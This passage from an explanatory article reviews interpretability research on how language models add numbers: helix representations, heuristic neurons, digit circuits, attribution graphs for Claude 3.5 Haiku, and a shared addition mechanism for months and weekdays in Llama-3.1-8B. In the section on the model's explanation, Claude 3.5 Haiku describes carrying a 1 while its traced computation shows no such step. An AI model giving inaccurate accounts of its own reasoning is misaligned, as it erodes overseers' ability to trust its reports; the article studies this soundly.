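| Period 10 | 180° | 108° | 288° | Last digit 8 |
| Period 100 | 54° | 334.8° | 28.8° | Last two digits 08 |

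Suppose each circle then adds a wave of height 1 to the logits, with its peak at the angle in the fourth column. The answer 108 scores 4, while 107 and 109 score only about 1.1. But 98 and 118 score 3.81, because they differ from 108 only on the circle with period 100. This matches GPT-J's errors. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7 per cent were 10 too low and 27.9 per cent were 10 too high.

The number 8 also scores 4, since it has the same position as 108 on all four circles. Only the line, or a longer wave, can distinguish the two. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that many neurons contributed waves to the logits with a period of about 200, which might be long enough to do this.

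To illustrate the other description, suppose four neurons respond to the same sum, and each adds 1 to the logits of certain answers. The first raises answers from 90 to 120, the second even numbers, the third numbers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, and the fourth numbers whose tens digit is 0. Then 108 scores 4, and no other number scores more than 3. The second and third rules together fix the last digit as 8, as in the exact Chinese Remainder Theorem.

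These four neurons are made up. A real model has many more, and their rules overlap and are often unreliable. But the two calculations use much the same information. Both combine a rough size with remainders after division by 2 and 5, and both need something more to determine the tens digit.

### Where the descriptions overlap

The same activity in a single neuron can fit both the algorithmic and the heuristic accounts of addition, although *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) presents them as opposing views and the titles of the original papers make them seem so.

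A wave with period 10 that peaks at numbers ending in 8 has a height of 1 at those numbers, 0.81 at numbers ending in 7 or 9, and less elsewhere. A neuron that responds only when the height is above 0.9 implements the rule "the answer ends in 8". If the wave has a long period, a threshold near its peak makes the neuron respond to a range of answers. For a rule about two digits, such as 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units place, a neuron could add two waves and respond only when both are high.

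The classification test uses only the order in which a neuron ranks the problems, without a threshold. A pure wave with period 10 ranks all the answers ending in 8 first, so Nikankin and colleagues' procedure would give a perfect score to the kind of neuron that Kantamneni and Tegmark describe. The finding that 91 per cent of important neurons follow heuristics is therefore not evidence against waves.

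Some heuristics are much harder to describe as waves. For example, the numbers that begin with 1 are 1, 10 to 19, and 100 to 199. Each block is ten times as long as the one before, so no fixed period fits them. Nikankin and colleagues found something similar in the first MLP layer of Llama-3-8B, where one neuron responded to numbers near 17 and near 170. These numbers look alike when written down but are far apart in value and have different last digits. Building the neuron's response from waves would be possible but would take a large number of them. Nobody has counted how many important neurons are like this.

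The two descriptions also partly agree on the order of events. Nikankin and colleagues chose four addition neurons at random to illustrate Llama-3-8B. The two in layers 16 and 17 responded to the input numbers, and the two in layer 31 responded to the answer. In GPT-J, too, the earlier MLPs mainly read a and b, and the later ones mainly read a + b. Late heuristic neurons might convert a helix for the sum into logits.

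The teams still disagree about the middle of the computation. According to the Clock account, the model first builds a representation of a + b using a procedure that works the same way for every pair of numbers, and later neurons only read it. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered combination of rules with no such common procedure. Identifying the step missing from Kantamneni and Tegmark's account would settle the disagreement.

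The two studies share models but tested them differently, which also makes their results harder to compare. Nikankin and colleagues gave the models bare sums with numbers up to 300, and GPT-J got only 23 per cent of the additions right. Kantamneni and Tegmark added a short instruction and kept the numbers below 100, and GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right. Both teams mostly analysed sums that the models could do, so they studied different samples of the models' behaviour. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found a sharp break in GPT-J's number representations at 100, so their helix may not apply to many of the sums that Nikankin and colleagues studied.

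### Digits as a third description

Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, propose that a model represents each digit separately. They began by looking at the errors models make in addition. For 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833, a model is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 834. When they asked Llama-3-8B to add four to eight numbers, about 80 per cent of its wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the last.

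They then trained probes to find a circle for each digit, with the ten possible values spaced evenly around it. The probes recovered every digit of a number correctly 91 per cent of the time in Llama-3-8B and 92 per cent in Mistral-7B, averaged over layers from the third onwards. The Llama result was surprising because its tokenizer represents a number such as 512 as a single token. Probes for base-5 digits were 67 per cent accurate in Llama and 72 per cent in Mistral, and probes for the other bases up to 14 were at most 16 per cent accurate. Probes that used a single circle for the whole number were less than 1 per cent accurate.

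To test whether the model uses these circles, Levy and Geva gave it problems of the form x + 0 and moved its representation of one digit of x to the opposite side of that digit's circle. Moving the tens digit of 375, for example, should make the model answer 325. The model gave exactly the intended answer in 10 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. A comparable intervention along a line succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time. The circles influence the answer, but the low rate of exact success suggests that the model may also use other representations.

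A probe may not be able to distinguish separate digit circles from a helix. On the helix's circle with period 100, the numbers from 60 to 69 occupy an arc of 32.4 degrees, and the arcs for different tens digits do not overlap, so without noise a suitably rotated probe could read every tens digit correctly from this one smooth circle. The last digit is the position on the circle with period 10. The hundreds digit would need a circle with period 1,000, which Kantamneni and Tegmark did not test.

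In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) looked for digits in the computation itself by identifying MLP neurons whose activity depended on the units, tens or hundreds. They then replaced one group's activations with those from another sum. For example, the model normally answers 578 to 347 + 231. If the units neurons' activations come from 261 + 512 = 773, only the last digit should change, giving 573. In Llama-3-8B, the intended change occurred in 51 per cent of cases for the units, 33 per cent for the tens and 68.5 per cent for the hundreds.

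Baeumel and colleagues suggest that some heuristics are parts of these digit circuits. A neuron for answers that leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 5 would help with the units digit, and one for answers from 900 to 999 would help with the hundreds digit. In a small sample, neurons' rules usually matched their digit group. However, the digit groups are far larger than Nikankin and colleagues' circuit. In Llama-3-8B, the groups included on average about 60 per cent of a layer's MLP neurons. Baeumel and colleagues selected neurons for their sensitivity to a digit, so some may not affect the answer.

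### What later work has changed

Later studies confirmed parts of both 2024 accounts. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found waves in the number representations of language models generally, but only some of the models arranged numbers so that a linear classifier could separate them. In *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Feucht, Haklay and colleagues connected waves to individual neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. They found that 28 neurons in one MLP layer fell into groups with different periods. This result fits the pattern in GPT-J, where MLPs compute the periodic part, better than the division of roles that Zhou and colleagues inferred from GPT-2-XL.

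In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama 3 models the same problems as symbols, Python code and short stories, and found that many of the same heuristic neurons were important in all three formats. For addition in Llama-3-8B, 53.9 per cent of the shared neurons had exactly the same set of rule types in every format. The most common rule type concerned digit patterns in the answer, followed by remainders and then ranges. One might expect this order if many heuristics were parts of a digit-by-digit method.

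Naganna and colleagues also took sums that a model got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 per cent of the addition failures. They conclude that the formats use the same circuit in different states. But the neurons may already carry the answer by the layers they patched, so the experiment shows that both formats can use the same late neurons but is weaker evidence about what went wrong earlier in the failed run.

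Carrying may be a better way to compare the descriptions. Separate digit circuits need a separate carry from units to tens, but a helix does not, because adding two angles on its period-100 circle gives the last two digits together. When Baeumel and colleagues inserted the activations of units neurons from a sum with a carry, Llama-3-8B usually changed the last digit of its answer without increasing the tens digit. They infer that another part of the model handles carries.

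The evidence from errors is mixed. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J's answers were no more likely to be 10 too low when the units required a carry, and they attribute those errors to the step that reads the answer from the helix. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) traces most errors to carries that are one too low or one too high. In those cases the model's activations were close to the boundary between two neighbouring digits, while its other errors were more scattered. The studies used different models and sums, so GPT-J may add differently, or carries may matter more in longer sums.

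## Parallel approximate and exact pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Carrying is also where Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to depart from the method taught in schools. In March 2025 Anthropic, which develops Claude, published two papers on the inner workings of this lightweight model, released in October 2024. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) explained how they traced the model's computations and tried the technique on the sum 36 + 59. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined where else the model uses the same parts and what it writes when asked how it added. Both papers describe the model working out the rough size of the sum and its last digit along parallel paths and then combining them, with no step in the traced paths that carries a 1 from the units to the tens.

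### Replacing neurons with features

Single neurons in a language model are hard to label because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLP layers with units that are easier to interpret. They call these units features, though the units need not have anything to do with the sines and cosines of Fourier features.

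Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer. If what it reads matches its input weights closely enough, the feature becomes active and contributes to the imitation of that layer's MLP and of every later one:

aℓ = JumpReLU(Eℓ xℓ)

MLP output at layer ℓ ≈ D₁,ℓ a₁ + D₂,ℓ a₂ + … + Dℓ,ℓ aℓ

Here xℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, aℓ is the list of feature activations, and E and D are learned matrices. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training penalises both inaccurate imitation and having many features active at once. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of about 235 active per token.

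An attribution graph shows how the active features influenced one another on a single prompt. To build one, the researchers run the prompt through the model and hold the attention weights fixed at the values they took. They also add an error term wherever the transcoder's imitation differs from the real MLP output. Each feature's input is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier parts of the graph:

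contribution of feature s to feature t = activation of s × weight from s to t

The graph starts from the prompt's tokens and the error terms and ends at the most probable outputs. It is too large to read, so a program removes the parts with little influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of features and other nodes by a factor of ten, and the smaller graph explains 20 per cent less of the behaviour. Hundreds of nodes may remain, so the researchers group similar ones by hand to draw a simpler diagram.

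The error terms make each graph reproduce the model's output on its prompt exactly, so a graph for 36 + 59 will end in 95 even if its features don't reflect how the model computes the sum.

### From 36 + 59 to 95

Ameisen and colleagues gave the model the prompt "calc: 36+59=". To find out what each feature does, they also ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted the feature's activity at the equals sign on a 100-by-100 grid. The model got every sum right. Features that respond to one of the two numbers produce horizontal or vertical stripes, while features that respond to the sum produce diagonal lines. A third common pattern is separate points or patches, where the first number meets one condition and the second meets another. The researchers call these lookup-table features because they work like entries in an addition table.

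These plots give a complete record of how a feature behaves on two-digit sums, which researchers rarely have for other tasks. They also helped the team correct some mistakes. From ordinary text alone, the team had thought a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" represented sums ending in 5, because a 5 tended to come next.

The graph for 36 + 59 has three main paths:

| Path | Features for the inputs | Lookup-table feature | Feature for the sum |
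|---|---|---|---|
| Low precision | near 30; near 59 | near 40 plus near 50 | near 92 |
| Moderate precision | 36; add something near 57 | near 36 plus near 60 | near 92 |
| Last digit | ends in 6; add something ending in 9 | ends in 6 plus ends in 9 | ends in 5 |

The feature labels are approximate. Some size features respond to a range of only 2 numbers and others to a range of 50, so a feature labelled "near 30" can be active for 36. The features for rough size and last digit together activate one for sums ending in 95, and all of these features raise the logit of 95. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last few layers.

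Most retellings mention two paths instead of three. Lindsey and colleagues already describe a single low-precision path alongside the one for the last digit, as does Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers. There are two paths if one sorts features by what they contribute to the answer, and three if one also sorts the size features by precision. Precision varies by degrees, and the researchers drew the line between low and moderate by hand. Ameisen and colleagues also found less common features for remainders after division by 2, 5, 25 and 50, which someone else might have counted as separate paths.

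### How a rough size replaces the carry

Each last digit appears exactly once in any ten consecutive numbers. If the model can correctly narrow the answer down to fewer than ten consecutive numbers, the last digit is enough to pick it out. For 36 + 59, if the rough size limits the answer to the numbers from 88 to 96, the only one that ends in 5 is 95.

The tens digits alone would not narrow the answer enough. A number in the thirties plus a number in the fifties can be anything from 80 to 98, which includes both 85 and 95. Children learn to choose between them by noticing that 6 + 9 is more than 9 and carrying a 1. The model can instead use narrower ranges for the two numbers. If a feature responds only when the first number is between 34 and 38 and the second is between 58 and 62, the sum must be between 92 and 100, and 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5. In general, a range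 of m numbers plus a range of n numbers gives m + n − 1 possible sums, so the last digit is enough to identify the sum whenever m + n is no more than 11.

Real features fade gradually at the edges of their range, but the principle is the same. If the estimate is off by less than 5, the nearest number with the right last digit is the right answer. For example, if the estimate is 92 and the last digit is 5, the answer is 95, which is 3 away, rather than 85, which is 7 away. The estimate already takes rough account of both units digits, so no separate feature has to represent the carry. A model that adds this way should be off by 10 when its estimate is too far off, and this is the most common error that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in GPT-J. Claude 3.5 Haiku made no errors on these sums, so there are no mistakes to test this account against.

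Researchers have looked for an explicit carry in other models without much success. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, tested whether a model has an internal variable that records the carry from the units. The test swapped activations between sums with a carry and sums without one. The middle layers seemed to hold such a variable when the carry always changed along with the tens digit of the answer, but the activations could have represented that digit instead. With randomly chosen pairs of sums, where the two did not always change together, the test failed completely.

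Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, obtained a similar result with Olmo-3-7B, an open model, on sums of up to six digits. Dalton could read the carries from the model's activations using probes, but changing the activations did not reliably change the carry. The test used 64 pairs of problems in which a different carry should alter exactly one digit of the answer. A method that learns which part of an activation to swap produced the predicted answer in 12.5 per cent of cases in the finished model and 1.6 per cent in an earlier version. Directly replacing activations never produced it. Dalton notes that the carry may be spread over many places, or that the interventions may have targeted the wrong ones.

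The carry errors reported in *The Shape of Addition* do not settle the matter either. The paper infers carries from the model's output. It assumes that the model adds the digits in each column correctly, so it counts a digit that is 1 too low as a missing carry. A slightly low estimate of the sum's size could also produce that wrong digit.

### Why the model needs a step in between

Ameisen and colleagues also explain why features for the two numbers do not activate a feature for the sum directly. Each feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is above a threshold. With attention held fixed, the total for the sum a + b has the form

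T(a, b) = u(a) + v(b) + constant

where u(a) comes from the first number and v(b) from the second. For any two sums a + b and c + d, it follows that

T(a, b) + T(c, d) = T(a, d) + T(c, b)

because both sides contain the same terms. If the feature is active on a + b and on c + d, both totals on the left are above the threshold. The totals on the right add up to the same amount, so at least one of them must be above the threshold too. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint.

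A feature that detects every sum ending in 5 must be active on 36 + 59 and on 37 + 58. By the constraint, it must then also be active on 36 + 58, which is 94, or on 37 + 59, which is 96. So no feature can detect all the sums ending in 5, and only those, in a single step.

Lookup-table features avoid this problem because each one covers only some of the pairs with a given result. For example, if u(a) is 1 when a ends in 6 and 0 otherwise, v(b) is 1 when b ends in 9 and 0 otherwise, and the threshold is 1.5, then the feature is active only when a ends in 6 and b ends in 9. Ten such features, from "0 plus 5" to "9 plus 6", cover every way of getting a last digit of 5, and a feature in a later layer can respond to any of the ten. A complete last-digit table needs 100 entries, or 55 if order doesn't matter, compared with 10,000 for a table of all two-digit sums.

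The weights between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku fit this arrangement. Features for sums ending in 5 receive input from the 6-plus-9 features, the 7-plus-8 features and others like them. The 6-plus-9 features also send input to features for sums ending in 15, 25 and so on, which probably activate only when the size features also support them. Ameisen and colleagues call this a "Graph of Heuristics", in contrast to the unordered bag of heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found.

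The constraint makes some intermediate step necessary, but it need not be a table. The small networks that McCracken and colleagues studied have the same constraint, and they pool the outputs of many wave-like neurons instead of using a table.

The derivation also depends on holding attention fixed. In Nanda and colleagues' transformer, attention multiplied the coordinates of the two numbers, and such a product does not have the form u(a) + v(b). If attention in Claude 3.5 Haiku combines the two numbers in a similar way, the graph would not show it.

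### Suppressing one path at a time

To check the graph against the real model, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed one group of features at a time during the sum 36 + 59:

| Suppressed features | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| None | 95 |
| First number ends in 6 | 98 |
| Second number ends in 9 | 91 |
| Lookup: ends in 6 plus ends in 9 | spread over a range of about 5 numbers |
| Sum ends in 95 | spread over a wider range |

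Suppressing either of the features for a last digit reduced activity along the whole last-digit path but left the features for the sum's size mostly intact. Suppressing the features for "near 30" or "near 59" had the opposite effect. This is good evidence that the two kinds of path are separable, at least for this sum. The wrong answers, 98 and 91, also support this, since both have the right tens digit.

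Doubling the remaining last digit would explain one of the wrong answers but not the other. Without the signal for 6, the only last digit left is 9, and 9 + 9 ends in 8. Without the signal for 9, only 6 is left, and 6 + 6 ends in 2, so the answer should be 92, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues advise taking such numerology "with a grain of salt".

The result for the lookup feature is easier to interpret. With the last-digit path disabled, the model should produce only an approximate answer, and a range of about 5 numbers is narrow enough that the last digit would have identified one of them.

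The experiments are a weaker test than they may appear. The researchers set features to a negative multiple of their normal activation because setting them to zero often had too little effect, perhaps because the features capture only part of each mechanism. Negative activations never occur in normal use, so Ferrando and colleagues' warning about unnatural states applies. The team also typically tried several ranges of layers and kept the one with the largest effect. Attention stays fixed in the experiments too, so the direct effect of one feature on the next is nearly certain to match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer, which the graph does not guarantee.

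### The same feature outside arithmetic

Lindsey and colleagues searched ordinary text for places where the feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was active. Many of these places had no plus sign and did not look like arithmetic.

One was an old table of astronomical measurements, with a start and end time in each row. The earlier periods had lasted 38 to 39 minutes and the latest began at minute 6, so the next number was likely to be 45. Another was a table of costs that rose by roughly $9,000 a month. The last cost was $26,880 and the next was $35,820, so the thousands went from 26 to 35.

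The third example was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. The graph for this prediction contained five features that the team recognised from simple sums. These five features worked with features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0.

The passage had already cited a different article from 1995, so the model could have copied the year. To test whether the addition feature mattered, the researchers replaced it with the feature for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9". The prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the model was adding. Suppressing the original feature had only a weak direct effect on the output but changed the prediction through later features.

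This experiment is stronger evidence than the feature's activity in the two tables, because it shows that the feature affects an answer outside explicit arithmetic. It also gives a reason to treat the computation of the last digit as one phenomenon across these varied tasks. The steps before the addition differ, however. The model has to recognise that a sum is needed and find the numbers to add, one of which, in the journal example, does not appear in the text. Lindsey and colleagues leave open how the model does either.

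The model can also use a sum as an intermediate step. In the graph for "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", which the model completes with 27, the features for 4 + 5 raise the logit of 9. They also activate features that use the 9 in the multiplication when other features indicate a further step. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that this may be a general way for the model to reuse a computation in several circuits.

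*Beyond the Readout* (2026) compared sums a model received as text with sums it received as pictures. In both cases, the activations that most affected the answer were in layers 42 to 45, at the last position before the model began its answer. The researchers replaced part of these activations with those from another problem and measured how often the answer changed as predicted, with a score of 0.831 for text and 0.747 for images. The two formats seem to lead to a similar state late in the network, but the earlier steps may differ.

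### The model's explanation of its answer

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer 36 + 59 in one word and then asked how it had got the answer. The model replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to make 9. The researchers also built a graph for the answer 95 in this conversation, in case the model had added differently than it did for "calc: 36+59=", and found the same groups of features.

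The explanation partly matches the graph, since the lookup feature for 6 and 9 corresponds to adding the ones digits. But the explanation also describes a carry and a sum of the tens digits, while the graph instead has estimates of the sum's size.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch between how the model adds and how it says it adds to training. The model learns to explain addition by imitating people's explanations, and learns to add because training adjusts its weights until the answers are right. Nothing in this process requires the two to agree. This account is plausible, but the graph they describe covers only the answer, so it does not show how the model produced the explanation.

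The exchange is a good reason not to take such an explanation as evidence of the model's method. It is weaker evidence that the model has no insight into its computation in general, because it covers only one sum and one question. "How did you get that?" can also be a request to justify the answer, and the schoolbook method is a correct justification. The exchange also doesn't rule out a carry somewhere in the model, because the graph leaves out part of the computation.

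The result also does not extend to steps that a model writes before it answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave its explanation after answering, so the explanation could not affect the answer. In Dalton's study, writing out its reasoning first raised the finished Olmo-3-7B model's accuracy by 6.2 percentage points on problems that it completed both with and without written steps. Blocking the model's attention to its written statements about carries changed its later predictions more than blocking its attention to random statements. So a model may depend on a carry that it has written down, even if researchers cannot find one that it uses when it answers directly.

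### How much the graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose the published examples from these successes. Addition is probably among the easiest cases, because researchers can run every two-digit sum and see which ones activate a feature.

Even in the successful cases, the transcoder reproduces the MLP outputs imperfectly. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent, averaged over the layers. This figure covers the MLP outputs as a whole, so it doesn't measure how much of the addition is missing from the graph. The part the transcoder misses could have little to do with addition, or it could include an important step.

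Ameisen and colleagues also tested whether a transcoder responds to changes as the original model does, using a smaller research model with 18 layers. They made the same change to the activations of both and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over the following layers. A graph may therefore be more reliable for a feature's immediate effects than for long chains of effects.

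Another limitation is that the graph treats attention as fixed, so it shows what information attention moved to the equals sign but not why. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, the model correctly chose 1945 from a list of possible years for the end of the Second World War. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because a feature marked B as the correct option, but not how the model had identified it as correct. To address this problem, Neuronpedia, a website where researchers build and share these graphs, added a version in 2026 that also traces attention.

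The groupings also depend on human judgement. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering and found that no method could produce all the groups they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique that reduces the manual work. But *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which extends the graphs to models that process images, still relies on human experts to derive the final circuit.

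The lookup tables may partly be a product of the method. In *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* (August 2025), Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations warn that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures. Their example is addition, where attribution graphs show lookup tables, whereas Kantamneni and Tegmark found a helix in other models.

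A circle of last digits illustrates how this could happen. A position on the circle is given by two coordinates, and for most digits neither is zero. A transcoder can represent the same information with ten features, one per digit, of which only one is active at a time. The penalty on active features favours the ten features, even if the model itself uses the circle. The interventions do not rule out a circle, because suppressing the feature for 6 would also disturb a circular representation of that digit.

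The joint article also notes that each graph records one computation and does not directly show how the model adds numbers in general. To look beyond single graphs, Ameisen and colleagues examined the weights between all the features active on two-digit sums. Most of these connections made sense given what the features responded to, which suggests that the pattern in 36 + 59 is typical of the model's two-digit addition. But they ran the suppression experiments only on that sum.

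Some evidence suggests that other models use similar features. Ameisen and colleagues found less precise versions of the same feature families in their 18-layer model. That model got 98.6 per cent of the two-digit sums right. Other groups have since rebuilt the method for small open Gemma, Llama and Qwen models and reproduced many of the original findings, but the joint article does not include a new graph for addition.

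The closest example comes from Goodfire, a company that studied how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Some features were active only when the first year ended in a number close to 11, and they lowered the logits of smaller numbers and raised those of larger ones. Others promoted large numbers whatever the first year was. One promoted even numbers after odd ones, which has no apparent use in this task. Here too the graph showed a collection of partial rules, and the Goodfire researchers suspect that some are narrow because the transcoder is biased towards sparse features.

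## One addition mechanism used for months, weekdays and hours

Researchers who examined a single addition task have mostly found several ways of doing it. In May 2026, Feucht and colleagues instead reported one mechanism used for several tasks. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?", with similar questions about weekdays and 24-hour time, and compared how it answered them with how it did ordinary sums. The calendar and clock questions are modular addition, with moduli of 12, 7 and 24, but the model seemed to do an ordinary sum first and then convert the result. For the August question, it seemed to compute 6 + 8 = 14 and then convert 14 to February.

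### Circles of months and weekdays

This was unexpected because language models do represent months on a circle. Engels, Michaud and colleagues found this in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into rarely active features, much as transcoders do for MLP layers. They grouped features that pointed in similar directions and plotted the activations each group could reproduce. In GPT-2 and Mistral-7B, one plot showed the months in calendar order around a circle, and another showed the days of the week around a circle.

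A model could answer the question about August by rotating half a turn on this circle, as the Clock adds 8 and 6 on a 12-hour clock. It would need no extra step to continue past December.

Engels and colleagues tested the circles by changing activations in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They replaced the activation at the month's token with its average over all prompts, changing only the average's position on the circle to that of a different month. In early layers, this affected the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. They concluded that the circles were the basic units of computation in these tasks.

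The experiment shows that later layers read the month from the circle, but not that they then rotate along it, because the researchers intervened before the model had combined the month with the number of months to add. A model could instead read August from the circle, convert it to 8 and add using ordinary numbers. Having the circle is also not enough to do the task. GPT-2 has one but got only 10 of the 144 month questions right, compared with 143 for Llama-3-8B.

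Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, give another reason for caution about the shape. They moved Llama-3.1-8B's representation of a weekday steadily round the circle at layer 2. The output barely changed near each of the seven days and changed quickly in between, so the circle behaves more like seven separate states than a continuous range. Adding whole days would require only those seven points, so this finding does not rule out rotation.

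### Where the model combines its inputs

Feucht and colleagues looked for the place where the model combines the month with the number to add. Their method, distributed alignment search, is a form of patching that learns which part of an activation to replace. For example, take the prompts "two months after April" and "six months after October". If some part of the activation represents the starting month, copying that part from the second prompt into the first should change the answer from June to December. The method searches for a few directions, the columns of a matrix R, that make such swaps work as often as possible:

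new activation = h₁ + R Rᵀ(h₂ − h₁)

Here h₁ is the activation on the prompt that the model is answering, and h₂ is the activation on the other prompt.

The researchers ran the search separately for each task, in every layer, at the last token of the prompt. All four searches pointed to the MLP in layer 18. Just before this MLP, they could swap the starting value or the number added. Just after it, they could swap the answer. On pairs of prompts that they had held back for testing, the swaps had the predicted effect this often:

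| Task | Starting value (before the MLP) | Number added (before the MLP) | Answer (after the MLP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Ordinary sums | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

Swapping the inputs worked much less well after the MLP. For the starting month, the success rate fell by about 80 percentage points, as one would expect if the MLP had turned the two inputs into an answer.

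The pattern is weakest for ordinary sums, where the two inputs were only partly separable before the MLP. The model may already have begun to combine them by then. The tasks' use of the same layer suggests a shared mechanism but doesn't establish one, since one layer can carry out many unrelated computations.

The researchers also looked for the circle of months where the model combines its inputs. They found it at the month's own token throughout the layers. At the last token, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, although the answer itself was available from layer 18. The circle of twelve therefore seems to reappear only after the model has done the addition.

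### Moving totals between tasks

If layer 18 produces an ordinary number in every task, the model should still be able to use that number when researchers move it from one task to another. Feucht and colleagues took activations from sums such as 6 + 8 and inserted them into month questions, changing only the directions that their search had found. The model should then answer February, the fourteenth month counting from January, whatever the question was. When they inserted activations at layer 18, the model gave the predicted answer at least 40 per cent of the time in each of the three tasks. For months, it did so about as often as it answers unaltered questions correctly.

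Patching in the other direction reveals the intermediate total. When the researchers inserted the activation from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, the model tended to answer 14 and never answered with a month. Totals of 3 and 15 both lead to March, but they produced different answers in this experiment, which could not have happened if the model represented the total as a position on a circle of twelve.

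The same test works on questions the model gets wrong. For "twenty months after October", the total is 30 and the right answer is June. On month questions the model got wrong, patching produced the correct total in 63 per cent of interventions. In those cases, the model apparently added correctly but failed to turn the total into a month. The success rate for all month questions was similar, at over 60 per cent, so many of the remaining failures may come from the patching rather than the addition.

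That overall figure counts answers exactly 100 too high as successes. The model often gave such a number a high probability, and sometimes preferred it to the right answer, giving 114 instead of 14. The researchers call this the "+100 echo" and suggest that the model does not represent the hundreds place in calendar questions because the totals are always small. The echo also fits a representation made of waves whose periods all divide 100, which, like the circles of Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix, is the same for 14 and 114.

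Weekday activations produced totals that were consistently 4 too high, as if Monday were day 5 instead of day 1. In a later steering experiment, counting Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2, worked best. The researchers chose each numbering because it fitted the results, and they do not claim to understand how the model numbers the days. Weekday patching is therefore weaker evidence than month patching, where the usual numbering worked without adjustment.

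### Steering with waves learned from sums

To find out what form the totals take, Feucht and colleagues trained probes on ordinary sums alone. For every period from 1 to 150, the probes tried to read the sine and cosine of a + b from the model's activations. They did this well for periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20. The signal for longer periods was more diffuse, and the researchers chose 50 and 100 partly because these suit base 10. When they applied the same probes to calendar questions, they found circles with the same periods. For "six months after August", the positions are:

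| Period | Position of 6 | Position of 8 | Position of the total | Totals up to 36 that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | all even numbers |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4, 9, 14, 19, 24, 29, 34 |
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 4, 14, 24, 34 |
| 20 | 6 | 8 | 14 | 14, 34 |
| 50 | 6 | 8 | 14 | 14 |

The largest total in the month questions was 36, so these five circles are enough to identify 14. None of the circles has a period of 12.

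*Successor Heads* (2023) had earlier suggested that base-10 features are also used outside arithmetic. It studied an attention head in Pythia-1.4B that turns an item into the next one in its sequence, such as Monday into Tuesday. It found features for an item's position modulo 10 that could be used to steer the model across different kinds of sequence.

Feucht and colleagues used their probes for steering too. To change a question's total to n′, they moved the activation at layer 18 to a new point on each circle:

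new point for period T = α r × (cos(2πn′/T), sin(2πn′/T))

Here r is the old point's distance from the centre, and α sets the strength of the intervention. For example, "four months after March" has a total of 7, and steering it to 6 should change the answer from July to June. On average across all prompts, the model's answers moved to the intended targets in all four tasks. The probes' training data contained no calendar questions, so this is good evidence that the waves from ordinary sums affect calendar answers.

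But the researchers had to set α to 10, which puts each point ten times as far from the centre as it normally is. At their normal size, the waves are evidently too weak to override whatever else in the model affects the answer. Steering worked for most targets on "seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January". Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, the team's account for general readers, acknowledges that the need for such strong steering leaves the explanation incomplete.

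### Twenty-eight neurons

The researchers then looked for neurons in layer 18 whose output weights pointed largely along the answer directions for ordinary sums. Only 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of the layer's MLP, passed their threshold. Using the same threshold, they found 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these were among the 28.

Feucht and colleagues chose the threshold by eye, so the exact number has no special significance. The ablations are more informative:

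| Task | Normal accuracy | Only the 28 active in layer 18's MLP | The 28 removed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months (adding 1 to 12) | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 8.3% |
| Weekdays (adding 1 to 7) | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 14.3% |
| Hours (adding 1 to 24) | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 4.2% |
| Ordinary sums | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 0.5% |

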